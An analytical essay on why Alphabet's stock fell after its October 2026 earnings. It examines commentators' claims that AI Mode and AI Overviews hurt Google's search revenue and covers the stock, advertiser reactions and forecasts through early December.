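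Battelle called the fall a "(complicated) overreaction." He pointed out that Google had made AI Mode a full part of its main search product less than two quarters earlier, that its AI ads were even newer, and that until recently it had shown them only in the United States. He thought the company may have been too cautious over the past year and could show many more ads if it needed to. He predicted when the stock would recover, and noted that it had last traded around $278 in March 2026 and was still up 90 percent over five years.

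The price in March doesn't show whether $325 was too high in October or $284 was too low. Google's advantage over Anthropic and OpenAI is a good reason to expect it to survive, but investors had priced its shares for fast growth, and even a healthy company's shares can fall when growth looks likely to be a little slower.

The argument about timing is stronger, since Google should easily recover some of the lost revenue as it brings the ads to more countries. If investors treated the third quarter as a sign of what AI search will always earn, they were too pessimistic. But if more ads make AI Mode feel cluttered, people can now switch to a chatbot, as Smith's argument implies. Google built most of its long record in advertising when people had fewer alternatives.

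Davenport and Battelle would need to show that investors lowered their expectations by more than the news justified. In the illustration above, a cut of less than half a percentage point in expected yearly growth accounts for the whole fall. Nobody can forecast a company's long-term growth that precisely, so both $325 and $284 can be reasonable prices. For the same reason, the fall does not show that investors had discovered a serious problem in Google search.

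### Why the fall cannot be divided among its causes

Alphabet published its search revenue, profit, cash flow and cloud results together, and its executives discussed them all on one call. Several of these results surprised investors at once, so the change in the stock price measures only their combined effect.

The causes may also have made each other worse. An investor might accept heavy spending as long as search keeps producing the cash to pay for it, and might accept slower search growth at a company that spends little. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the search slowdown or the cash outflow alone would have lowered the stock by 3 percent, but together they lowered it by 12.6 percent. Removing either one would have reduced the fall by 9.6 points. Search and spending would then each have caused most of the fall, and their shares would add up to more than the whole.

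Analysts and journalists gave their explanations after the fall and had not asked the sellers for their reasons, so the explanations are only partly helpful. Arounian and Newton looked at the same results and ranked the causes differently. But analysts at banks and research firms regularly talk to large investors, so the fact that Wedbush and Citi both put search first is some evidence that it mattered to sellers.

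Most of the fall happened on Wednesday evening. The price Huamani reported, $289.95, was 10.8 percent below that day's close, so about 85 percent of the eventual fall had already happened by 6:29 p.m. News that came out on Thursday can explain only the rest. Eastmoney reported the price target cuts by Morgan Stanley and TD Cowen at 3:24 a.m. New York time, several hours after the stock had dropped, so the cuts may have added a little to the selling but didn't start it.

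The evening price doesn't show how much of the fall was due to search and how much to spending, because Huamani's story already included remarks from the call. By then investors had the published figures, Pichai's claim about queries and Ashkenazi's warning about spending in 2027. Minute-by-minute prices from that evening would show how much of the drop came before the call and how the stock moved when Schindler said that AI Mode earned less. Even those prices would be hard to interpret, since investors were still taking in the written results while they listened.

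## Kennedy's argument of 30 October and how well it holds

Dan Kennedy has run the blog Media Nation since 2005 and asks readers to support it for $6 a month. It deals mostly with the future of local news, which is also the subject of his book *What Works in Community News* (2024). He published *Google Zero comes for Google* at 8:36 a.m. New York time on 30 October, the morning after Alphabet's fall. He took "grim satisfaction" in the fall because he thought it was caused by the same forces Google was using to deprive news organizations of visits.

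Kennedy began with the size of the fall, nearly 13 percent or $500 billion. He thought a "major part of the reason" was the AI summaries at the top of Google's search results, which were doing "exactly the same" to Google as to media companies by keeping users on Google's site and away from pages with ads. He then cited Chartbeat's figures on lost search traffic and concluded that Google Zero had hit local news outlets especially hard. As evidence that it had now reached Google, he quoted an article from the technology site Gizmodo, *Google Eats Its Own Tail (and Profits) With AI Summaries* by Dellinger (2026), about what Philipp Schindler had told investors.

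Kennedy also said that Google can't abandon AI search, because people would move to another company's AI. He mentioned that his own main search engine is now Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. He then turned to the discussion site Reddit, which was preparing to make users log in, and ended by saying that Big Tech's plans were starting to go wrong while everyone waits for the AI bubble to burst.

Chartbeat's figures only loosely support Kennedy's conclusion about local news. Chartbeat sorts publishers by page views, and its small ones include health and gardening sites, while a big-city newspaper can be both local and large. Many local outlets are small, so he is probably right that they lost a lot, but Chartbeat doesn't report figures for them separately.

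### How Schindler's statement changed as people retold it

On the call, Schindler gave lower earnings from AI Mode as one of several reasons why search revenue was growing more slowly, and he ranked exchange rates first. Early that evening, Southern (2026), in *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth*, also described the lower AI Mode earnings as one reason among others.

The Gizmodo article appeared the next afternoon. Dellinger correctly wrote that AI Mode had cut into Google's search business, but his next sentence described Schindler as talking about the "AI-generated responses" that Google "now overwhelmingly serves" whenever people search for anything. That description sounds more like AI Overviews, since people normally have to choose AI Mode. It also overstates how common the overviews are, at least by the figures from early 2026, when they appeared on about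 42 percent of searches in Agarwal and Sen's experiment. Kennedy quoted only the second sentence, so his readers didn't see the words "AI Mode".

Bruce Simpson, who writes the New Zealand technology column Aardvark Daily, made a similar change on the same day as Kennedy. *Google shoots itself in the foot?* (Simpson, 2026) quoted a report by the British technology site The Register that Alphabet's shares dived after the company admitted "AI-powered searches" earn it less. That phrase could cover both products, but Simpson applied it only to the summaries. He also explained the lower earnings by saying that people no longer need to click links on the results page, which Schindler had not said.

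Three weeks later, Landymore (2026) opened *Google's Embrace of AI Is Backfiring Spectacularly* by describing how AI Overviews keep people from seeing ads. He then wrote that Schindler had admitted AI Mode was the reason for the disappointing growth, leaving out the exchange rates and the other reasons.

| Account | AI product | What it is supposed to have affected |
|---|---|---|
| Schindler, 28 October | AI Mode | Growth in search revenue, with several other causes |
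| Southern, 28 October | AI Mode | Growth in search revenue, with other causes |
| The Register, 29 October | "AI-powered searches" | Revenue per search, and then the share price |
| Dellinger, 29 October | "AI-generated responses" | The ad business and the missed revenue forecast |
| Simpson, 30 October | AI summaries | Ad revenue |
| Kennedy, 30 October | AI summaries | A "major part" of the stock's fall |
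| Landymore, 20 November | AI Overviews and AI Mode | Growth in search revenue, with no other cause |

Other writers changed different details. Ehsan wrote that executives were admitting growth in AI search was "costing them money", which is true only to the extent that AI Mode replaces searches that would have earned more. A caption in Abu-Fadel's article put AI Mode's earnings "well below" those of traditional search, although Google has never published the difference. Casey Newton of Platformer, in *What Google and Reddit's bad days have in common* (2026), concluded that advertisers were getting less from AI Mode, but Schindler had said only that Google was. An advertiser that pays for three good clicks where it used to pay for five gives Google less money but may be happy with the result.

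The difference between AI Mode and AI Overviews matters most to Kennedy's argument. Google has said that AI Mode earns less than ordinary search, but it has not said so of AI Overviews, and no outsider has measured a loss from them. If Kennedy had written about AI Mode, Google's own statement would have supported part of his claim.

In his defense, the two products had become hard to tell apart. Since May 2026, anyone who asks a follow-up question under an overview has continued in AI Mode, so an overview may well be the start of a less profitable search. Kennedy did not make that argument, and Google has not said how many AI Mode sessions start this way.

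### How much of the fall AI search can explain

Kennedy's evidence concerns revenue, but his claim is about the share price. A rough calculation can estimate how much of the fall in the share price the lost revenue could explain. Judging from the other causes Google gave, AI Mode probably took no more than one or two percentage points off search growth in the third quarter. Each point is about $0.57 billion, or 1 percent of search revenue in the same quarter a year earlier. If that loss recurred every quarter indefinitely, it would total $2.3–4.5 billion a year, or perhaps $1.9–3.8 billion after tax. At an illustrative valuation of 33 times yearly cash flow, this would lower the company's value by $63–126 billion.

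That is between an eighth and a quarter of the $500 billion. An eighth is hardly "a major part", though a quarter might be.

But the calculation assumes that the loss stays the same size, and investors had reason to think it might grow. Newton thought Schindler's remark attracted attention because AI Mode seems to be the future of search in many valuable categories. Suppose the remark led investors to lower their forecast of Alphabet's long-term growth by only 0.2 percentage points a year. Starting from the same multiple, the gap between the return they demand and the growth they expect would widen from 3 points to 3.2. The company would then be worth 3 ÷ 3.2, or about 94 percent, of its previous value, which alone would explain half of the fall.

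Kennedy could be right about the stock, but he didn't show it, and the published results don't settle the matter because investors learned of the search slowdown and the cash outflow on the same evening. He also left out spending, which Newton thought had caused most of the fall. Even in the Gizmodo article Kennedy quoted, Dellinger said Google's investment in AI was probably part of the reason for the selling.

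Kennedy went further in his headline, writing that Google's "own AI platform tanks its stock price" without mentioning other causes. This may be easier to defend than the sentence about summaries. If "AI platform" includes the data centers and chips behind Google's AI, it covers both the spending and AI Mode's weak earnings, which together could well have caused most of the fall. But nothing else in the post suggests that he meant the data centers.

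Kennedy's closing remark about a bubble also points to spending. Calling AI a bubble means that investors have paid more for AI companies than future profits will justify. Anyone who sold Alphabet for that reason was worried about commitments like those Rijo found in the company's quarterly filing, which include $924.4 billion of future purchases, and might have sold even if people had kept clicking ads as before. Kennedy expected the bubble to burst and also blamed the summaries for the fall, but he didn't say how the two were connected.

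### Which clicks Google loses

Kennedy's description of how the summaries hurt Google fits only a small part of its business. He wrote that they keep users from reaching "a page that would serve up some ads". If that page belongs to a newspaper, Google earns money from the ads only through Google Network, which brought in less than 6 percent of Alphabet's third-quarter revenue.

The results show some sign of the effect Kennedy had in mind. Google showed fewer ads on other companies' sites and apps than a year earlier, as one would expect if fewer people were reaching them. But the price per ad shown rose, and Network revenue still grew by 1.4 percent. In any case, the disappointing figure was for "Search and other", which Alphabet reports separately from Network revenue.

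One can also read the sentence more generously, taking the page with the ads to be Google's ordinary results page. Someone who asks a question in AI Mode never sees that page or its ads. This reading fits what Schindler said, but not the summaries Kennedy was writing about, which appear on the results page with the ads.

Simpson's explanation has a different flaw. He thought Google was losing ad revenue because people no longer clicked the links on the results page. Google doesn't charge for ordinary links, so it loses nothing directly when people ignore them.

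Landymore gave the most plausible account of how an overview could cost Google money. If the summary answers the question, people don't scroll down and don't see the ads lower on the page. This may happen on some searches. But Google can also place ads above or inside the overview, and Agarwal and Sen's experiment found no drop in ad clicks, though it could have missed a modest one.

Google's click figures were already public when Kennedy wrote, because the filing that contains them has the same date as the results. Paid clicks had risen 8 percent in a year. AI answers may have slowed that growth, but the increase is hard to reconcile with a claim that people have stopped clicking on Google's ads.

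### What publishers lose and what Google loses

The comparison with publishers is strongest when it is about the clicks that bring in money. Suppose someone spills red wine on a carpet and asks Google what to do. A few years ago she might have opened a newspaper's household column, where the ads around the article earned the paper a cent or two. Or she might have clicked on an ad for a carpet cleaner, and the manufacturer would have paid Google a dollar. Now an AI answer tells her to blot the stain and use soda water. Because she has what she needs, she closes the page without clicking on anything, and the newspaper and Google each lose a click that could have earned them money.

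A story that Kennedy included offered better evidence for this version. In *Reddit CEO Says Google's AI Mode 'Does Not Drive Traffic'*, Southern (2026) reports that Steve Huffman, Reddit's chief executive, said AI Mode "does not drive traffic". A day earlier, Schindler had said that AI Mode earned Google less than ordinary search. If both men were right, AI Mode was sending few visitors to a large website and earning Google less per query. Huffman had a commercial reason to say this, since Reddit also sells its data to Google and can ask for more money if AI answers use its discussions without sending readers back.

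Reddit had been one of the sites that gained most from Google, which began to favor forum discussions in its results and reportedly paid $60 million a year to license Reddit's data. Reddit's warning about search traffic and daily users sent its own shares down 15 percent, but it came too late on 29 October to have contributed to Alphabet's fall that day. Newsroom America reported that Reddit's daily users in the United States had already fallen from 53.2 million to 50.7 million in one quarter. Huffman announced that Reddit would increasingly push people to log in, and Bell (2026) reported in *Reddit will force users to log in* that the first tests would take place outside the United States.

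Drawing on an article on the photography site PetaPixel, Kennedy mentioned the login plan only as a way to keep AI companies' bots from copying Reddit's discussions. Huffman did say he wanted to protect the data, but he also said that people who log in use the site more and give Reddit more information for choosing ads. Reuters' *Reddit Puts Logged in Experience First As Google AI Hits Traffic* (2026) focused on the loss of search visitors. So Reddit, like many publishers that had lost search traffic, was trying to turn passing visitors into regular ones.

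Reddit's ad revenue still grew by more than half, to $847 million. A site can evidently lose search visitors and still earn more, at least for a while, perhaps because many of those visitors read one discussion and leave. Reddit is therefore a less typical victim than the small publishers in Chartbeat's data.

Google's position is better still. When an AI answer costs a newspaper a reader, she is still on Google's page, where Google can show an ad beside the answer, and she may search again an hour later for something an advertiser will pay for. Google, unlike the newspaper, also decides how long the answer is and how many ads surround it.

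Google and small publishers have accordingly had different results. Google's quarterly search revenue grew by about 29 percent in the two years to September 2026 (1.15 × 1.12 ≈ 1.29), while the small publishers tracked by Chartbeat lost 60 percent of their search visits over a two-year period that partly overlaps with this one. Google might have grown faster without AI answers, so its growth doesn't prove that they cost it nothing. But these results are too different for Kennedy's "exactly the same" to be right.

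A real Google Zero for Google would mean that people stopped visiting its search engine. The closest example in the post is Kennedy himself, who searches with Claude instead of Google. Others surely do the same, but Google's queries were growing at their fastest pace in five years, so such losses were not yet large enough to show in its totals.

### Whether Google could give up AI search

Other commentators shared Kennedy's view that Google can't abandon AI search. Chirag Shah had made the same point to Marketplace, and he described the present as a period of transition. Newton recalled that when he first used ChatGPT, it seemed obvious that its answers were better than Google's for many searches, so Google would have to respond.

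Whether this is right depends on how many people would leave. In the earlier invented case, 20 of 100 queries move to AI Mode and earn 4 cents each instead of 10. If Google then closed AI Mode, some of the 20 would return to ordinary search and earn 10 cents again, and the others would go to a rival and earn Google nothing. Google would lose money by closing it if more than 12 of the 20 went to a rival. In general, Google earns more by keeping AI Mode if the share of AI Mode queries that would otherwise go to a rival is larger than the share of revenue it gives up on each one, which is 60 percent here.

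That threshold is high if AI Mode earns very little, and it falls as the ads improve. The example also leaves out the most important cost of losing someone to a rival. A person who gets used to asking ChatGPT how heat pumps work may later ask it which one to buy, and Google would lose a search that would have earned it several dollars.

There is little evidence on how many people would leave Google. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, people who no longer saw AI Overviews found searching just as easy, and hardly any of them noticed the change. So Google could probably remove the overviews from many searches for a few weeks without driving people away. AI Mode may be different, because its users have usually chosen it and would notice if it disappeared.

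If Kennedy is right that people would leave, his claim about the stock gets weaker. AI search harms Google only if Google would earn more without it. If Google would have lost many users to ChatGPT or Claude, its AI answers have limited the damage. In that case the loss comes from good chatbots, which Google would have faced whatever it put at the top of its results. Kennedy can still say that Google earns less from these searches than it did before chatbots existed, but that is less ironic than his headline.

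Soon afterward some technology sites thought Google was retreating from AI Mode. On 30 October a user named Len Raleigh posted that the AI Mode button had vanished from Google's search bar in one of his browser sessions. He called it "just a test" and still had the button on other machines. Search Engine Roundtable reported his post on 3 November and said it couldn't reproduce the change. By the next day, according to Rijo, NewsBytes had repeated the story as fact, and an Android Authority headline had linked it to the fall in Alphabet's stock. Google had not commented, and that same week it was extending ads in AI Mode to more countries. Rijo's site had found in June that Google offered no setting to turn off either AI Mode or AI Overviews.

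Battelle, who posted the same day as Kennedy, also expected Google to press on. He thought it would deliberately build up advertising in its AI answers over the next two quarters by adding new formats and expanding to more countries. He predicted its "Q1 2027 earnings call" would set off a rally in the stock, unless the whole market crashed first.

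## What happened from November to early December 2026

Alphabet's stock recovered some of its loss in early November, then fell much lower than it had after the third-quarter results. It recovered to about $300, according to the German market report *Alphabet Aktie* (2026). *Alphabet-Aktie +15%* (2026) reported that a sell-off in AI stocks later in the month took the shares down to $238.05, and that by 1 December they had risen about 15 percent from there.

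| | Share price | Compared with 28 October |
|---|---|---|
| 28 October, close | $324.89 | – |
| 29 October, close | about $284 | −13% |
| 30 October, close | about $280 | −14% |
| Mid-November | $290.63 | −11% |
| November peak | about $300 | −8% |
| November low | $238.05 | −27% |
| About 1 December | about $274 | −16% |

The mid-November price, from *Alphabet (NASDAQ:GOOG) Shares Up 2%* (Hupp, 2026), is for the class C shares, which have no voting rights and trade at nearly the same price as the main class.

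Alphabet has about 12.3 billion shares, so the drop from $300 to $238 took roughly $760 billion off its market value. That is more than it lost on 29 October, but over a longer period. Alphabet published no quarterly results in those weeks, so investors weren't reacting to new figures on search revenue, though they may have reconsidered the earlier results.

In *How Is AI Really Impacting Google?*, Silverio (2026) wrote on 2 December that the stock had yet to recover and was down almost 6 percent for the year. It was Alphabet's second-worst January-to-November performance in a decade. The shares had ended 2025 at about $313, so a 6 percent loss would put them at about $295, about $20 above the price implied by the 15 percent rebound. The two figures may refer to different days.

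On either figure, Alphabet did no worse than the market over November as a whole, though its price swung much more. The S&P 500 lost about 3 percent and the Nasdaq almost 4 percent, according to Reuters' *Wall Street climbs; Alphabet and other AI stocks rebound* (2026), while Alphabet went from about $280 to $274 or higher. In *Alphabet Is Most Beat Down AI Company*, McIntyre (2026) wrote on 25 November that no other very large technology company in AI had done worse. He gave no figures, and the stock was probably close to its low that day.

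Other AI companies also had a bad month. Anthropic's shares fell below their IPO price of $83, then jumped 11 percent to $102 on 30 November, Reuters reported. Alphabet rose about 7 percent the same day. This suggests that the general mood about AI mattered more to investors than worry about Claude taking searches from Google, which might have moved the two stocks in opposite directions. However, one day's prices are weak evidence.

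Press reports linked Alphabet's biggest moves around the turn of the month more to AI than to search ads. *Google holt im KI-Wettlauf auf* (2026) attributed the 7 percent gain to Google's progress in the AI race. Two days later the class C shares lost 2.7 percent, which dpa-AFX's *AKTIE IM FOKUS* (2026) attributed to renewed concern about heavy AI investment. The S&P 500 hardly moved that day, but communication services, Alphabet's sector, performed worst, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026).

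Nvidia's shares rose 2.7 percent on 1 December, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026), but fell more than 3 percent the next day after US lawmakers said its chief executive's explanations had not convinced them. On 4 December the Nasdaq Composite fell 2.3 percent and the S&P 500 fell 1.4 percent. 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Closes Down 1.4% as Nasdaq Leads a Broad Tech Retreat* (2026) interpreted the Nasdaq's larger fall as a sign that investors were leaving AI stocks rather than the stock market altogether.

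### What advertisers did

On 19 November *The New York Times* reported on advertisers unhappy with Google search, and Landymore summarized the article the next day. Marshall Evans, who helps small businesses advertise on Google, had cut one client's spending on search ads to $500 a month, from $2,000 a month a year earlier. He had moved the money to Reddit and the streaming service Tubi, among others, and complained about how much of the results page AI now takes up. Valerie Schlosser of the marketing agency VML called what was happening "arguably the biggest change in searcher behavior".

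Evans's client is an example of how AI answers could cost Google money without anyone leaving Google. But the client spends only $4,500 less per quarter, and about 140,000 clients would have to make the same cut to reduce Google's search revenue by 1 percent.

Even that assumes nobody takes their place. Suppose three equally good ads compete for one space, with bids of $6, $5.80 and $5.60 a click. The winner pays about $5.80. If that advertiser moves its budget to Tubi, the second one wins and pays about $5.60, so Google loses only about 20 cents a click. Google loses much more if the next bid is only $2, or if many advertisers leave at once. A reporter who looks will find unhappy advertisers in any year, and their stories don't show how many others bid more.

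Surveys cover more advertisers but have predicted Google's revenue poorly. MediaCat's *Search suffers as marketers anticipate pinch* reported that 42 percent of marketers surveyed by Mediaocean, an advertising technology company, planned to spend more on search in the second half of 2025, down from 54 percent for the first half. Half planned no change, which leaves about 8 percent who planned cuts. Google's search revenue then grew faster, by 15 and 17 percent in the two quarters. EMARKETER's *Marketers expect AI to chip away at Google's search dominance* reported that 64 percent of marketers in a September 2025 survey expected AI to change digital advertising mainly by reducing the use of traditional search engines. Google's queries have since grown at their fastest pace in five years.

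The research firm Forrester (not Duane Forrester, the newsletter writer) asked marketing chiefs about Google in the second quarter of 2026. Forrester's *Google Goes All-In* reports that most were satisfied with Google's products and thought Google outperformed the other ad platforms they used. Perloff's *Advertisers Can't Quit Google, Despite Complaints About Traffic and Ads* describes advertisers who kept spending even though they complained that Google showed their ads on searches they hadn't paid for.

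There is better evidence that other companies' advertising revenue is growing faster than Google's. EMARKETER's *FAQ on search advertising* cites a February 2026 forecast that Google's US advertising revenue would grow 5.6 percent that year, against 17.9 percent for Amazon and 14.2 percent for Meta. The forecast for Google may have been too low, since its worldwide advertising revenue grew more than 10 percent in the third quarter. EMARKETER's *US Search Advertising Forecast 2026* gives Google 48.5 percent of search ad spending. That market includes ads on shopping sites such as Amazon, which were taking business from Google before AI answers existed.

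Some of the money that advertisers move out of search stays with Google. Digiday described a travel company that in 2024 took half of what it spent on ads on searches for its own name and moved it into display and video ads, mostly on YouTube, which Google owns. Other companies chose TikTok, Reddit or Instagram. One agency estimated that its clients had cut their spending on ads on searches for their own brands by 10 to 20 percent because people were using search engines less.

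Moving a search budget to ChatGPT was still hard for a small business. OpenAI had lowered the entry cost of its advertising pilot from about $200,000 to $10,000 through partner companies, according to EMARKETER. Evans's client would have needed five months of its old search budget to cover the lower amount.

### Fewer clicks per ad, higher prices

Google reported in its quarterly filing that the average cost per click had risen 4 percent, but *Google's 10-Q Says CPCs Rose 4%* (Jarboe, 2026) described one advertiser who said its costs had tripled. Both can be right, because Google's average covers millions of auctions in many countries, and a few new competitors can make clicks very expensive in one town or trade. Jarboe advised advertisers to check, before moving their budgets, whether they were paying more for each click or their ads were appearing in worse positions.

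AI answers could raise the price of some search ads. An earlier Digiday article explained that AI overviews push ads further down the page, so marketers prefer keywords that are less likely to trigger an overview, and more bidders compete for those keywords. The advertising agency Tinuiti had measured a 9 percent rise in cost per click in one second quarter. Advertisers bear this cost first, and Google's revenue suffers only if they get so little for their money that they lower their bids or leave.

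In its fall 2025 study, the marketing agency Seer Interactive (2026) found that people clicked on a 20 percent smaller share of the ads they saw than a year earlier. The share fell on searches with and without AI answers, so the answers can't be the whole reason. Google's paid clicks rose 7 percent in the third quarter of 2025. If Seer's data were typical of all Google ads, which they may not be, Google would have had to show about a third more ads to get that many clicks (1.07 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 1.34).

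### More ads in AI Mode

On 12 November, two weeks after Google announced the expansion of ads in AI Mode, the search consultant Glenn Gabe posted screenshots of an AI Mode conversation about golf shoes. Four sponsored shoes appeared below the answer, introduced as options "available from local retailers", although only two showed a location. The answer's source links led to entries in Google's own product database, and clicking one opened a panel with more sponsored stores. Gabe wrote that Google was pushing more ads there "like we know they have to".

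*Google AI Mode gains local retailer ads after Search growth slows* (Rijo, 2026) reports that another analyst counted four ad placements in one answer. But people had already seen the sponsored stores in March, so Rijo did not treat the screenshots as proof that Google was reacting to its results. A question about golf shoes is also easy to earn money from, because shops will gladly pay for the click, and Google could have sold it on an ordinary results page too. The screenshots don't show whether Google can earn anything from the research questions that Schindler blamed for AI Mode's low earnings.

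Extra ads don't raise revenue in proportion either. Suppose an answer with one ad gets 3 clicks per hundred views. With four ads it might get 5, because most people who want shoes will click on only one ad. If the price per click stayed the same, Google would earn two thirds more from four times as many ads. Some users might also find the answer less useful.

Google emphasized to advertisers how people use AI search. Shivani Mohan of Google told them that queries had become three times as long and that one search in six was multimodal, meaning it included something besides typed text, such as an image. Rijo (2026), in *Google tells advertisers AI search queries now run 3x longer*, noted that Google's figures in May had covered only AI Mode in the United States. An advertiser who heard Mohan's version could easily think that all of Google search had changed that much. Neither figure shows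 whether people who click on ads in AI Mode buy anything.

On 1 December, Google opened click reports to website owners. The reports cover unpaid links, so they can't be used to work out what AI Mode earns. *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews & AI Mode* (Southern, 2026) reported that Google also planned to show a site's share of appearances in AI answers.

### The other worries about Alphabet

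McIntyre thought investors already knew that Google's AI was hurting its search business. He called this "old news" and listed newer risks. One involved a deal worth $1 billion a year under which Google's Gemini models power Apple's assistant Siri. Apple was also developing its own AI, which McIntyre worried might compete with Gemini on Apple's devices, though he thought Apple was unlikely to drop Gemini completely.

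The payment matters little to Alphabet, since $250 million a quarter is about 0.2 percent of its revenue. Losing access to Apple's customers would matter more. According to Silverio, Google pays Apple an estimated $20 billion a year to be the default search engine in Safari, which gives some idea of what those customers are worth to Google. If people ask Siri instead of opening a browser, Google could lose searches no matter which company supplies the AI. This risk is separate from how many ads people click beside Google's own answers.

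Only one of McIntyre's newer worries was about AI answers in Google search. He feared that if AI Overviews displaced ordinary results, some people might move to Claude for search and then use Gmail and Maps less too. Kennedy thought people would stay on Google but stop clicking. Google's query growth so far showed little sign of people leaving.

Two other worries were not directly related to search. Local rules were slowing the expansion of Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, and demand for AI might be too low to cover the cost of all the data centers. McIntyre was most concerned about the data centers. He said Alphabet had tens of billions of dollars in positive cash flow each year. That is true of cash from operations, but cash flow after capital expenditure had been negative for two quarters.

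### Two forecasts for 2027

Battelle predicted that AI ads would bring a rally at Alphabet's earnings call for the first quarter of 2027. His forecast probably can't be judged before spring 2027, since Alphabet held its call for the first quarter of 2026 in April. Morgan Stanley expected an earlier recovery. Around the end of November, the bank thought the decline that began in the summer was ending, according to IT-Times' *Alphabet-Aktie im Aufwind* (2026).

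On the other side, Thomas Monteiro, an analyst at Investing.com, told *The New York Times* that Google was trying to turn the best business of the past decade into "a different business that doesn't have the same advantages". He may have been thinking partly of ordinary search, where someone who types "plumber near me" has few comparable alternatives and many plumbers bid for the click. Google has strong rivals in the chatbot market, and a chatbot's answer has less room for ads. Duane Forrester also expected AI Mode to keep slowing search revenue.

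Silverio's conclusion is less one-sided. She found that AI had made the search market bigger but reduced Google's share of it, and that each search had become harder to earn money from. Google can still grow in such a market. For example, if Google has 90 percent of a market of 100, and the market expands to 140 while Google's share drops to 75 percent, its business grows from 90 to 105.

A rally in April would not prove Battelle right about ads. The stock rose 7 percent on 30 November without any news about search revenue, and it could fall in April on another increase in spending even if AI Mode ads were doing well. Growth in search revenue is a better but still imperfect test. If AI Mode took one or two percentage points off that growth in the third quarter, closing the gap in earnings would raise growth from 12 percent to only 13 or 14 percent, or somewhat more if AI Mode had already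 been reducing revenue.

Google will also be growing from a high base, because a weak dollar helped search revenue reach $60.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Growth of 14 percent would require about $68.9 billion in the first quarter of 2027. Exchange rates could cause Google to miss that figure even if its AI ads did everything Battelle hopes. The clearest confirmation would be a statement that an AI Mode query earns about as much as a similar ordinary search, together with paid clicks that grow about as fast as queries.

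Monteiro's view would gain support if search growth stayed at 12 percent or fell further through late 2027. By then the temporary causes would no longer explain the slowdown, and Google should have had ads in AI Mode in most large markets for a year. A falling cost per click would also support the view, because it would suggest that advertisers were competing less hard for Google's customers. Even then, some of the loss might be due to Amazon or ChatGPT rather than Google's own answers.
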